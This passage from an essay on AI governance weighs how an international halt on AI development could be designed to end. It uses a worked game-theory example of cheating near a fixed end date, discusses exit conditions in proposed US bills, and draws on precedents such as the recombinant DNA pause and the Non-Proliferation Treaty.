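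A fixed end date would avoid this deadlock, but it would weaken the halt as the date approached. Suppose each year of a halt is worth 2 units to each of two governments, and whoever breaks it first gains 5 units once and ends it permanently. A government that cheats with ten years left gives up 20 units to gain 5, but with two years left it gives up only 4, so it gains more by cheating. Its rival can foresee this and would do better to cheat a year earlier, and the same reasoning applies to the year before that.

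If a halt has no known end date but a 10 percent chance of ending each year, it can always be expected to last ten more years, so cheating never becomes worthwhile. In experiments, people playing similar games with a known end usually cooperate until shortly before the last round. A halt with a known end date might therefore hold for most of its term, but governments would spend the final years stockpiling chips and preparing to race.

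An exit condition avoids fixing the final year in advance, but it gives people a reason to hasten or delay meeting it. Under the bill by Sanders and Casar, opponents of AI could prolong the pause by delaying the new agency's rules. Under the data-centre bill, construction could resume as soon as Congress passed suitable protections, so the industry would want Congress to pass the weakest law that qualified. Conditions about alignment are harder to manipulate through politics but also harder to judge, because two governments could disagree about whether the same safety research was good enough.

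A halt should be easier to accept if it states how it could end. Biologists accepted the pause on recombinant DNA when they expected it to last only a few months, and governments joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty for 25 years before they made it indefinite. The treaty suggests a sensible design for an AI halt. The agreement would set conditions for ending the halt, members would review it every ten or twenty years, and it would continue unless they agreed that the conditions had been met. It would have no fixed end date, and each generation would have to hear the reasons for it again.

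Promising to lift the ban once alignment is solved would probably help for several decades. Over centuries, the promise would become less credible each time a review found that nobody had solved it. People who had accepted a delay would gradually realize that the ban was permanent, and would have to decide whether they still supported it.
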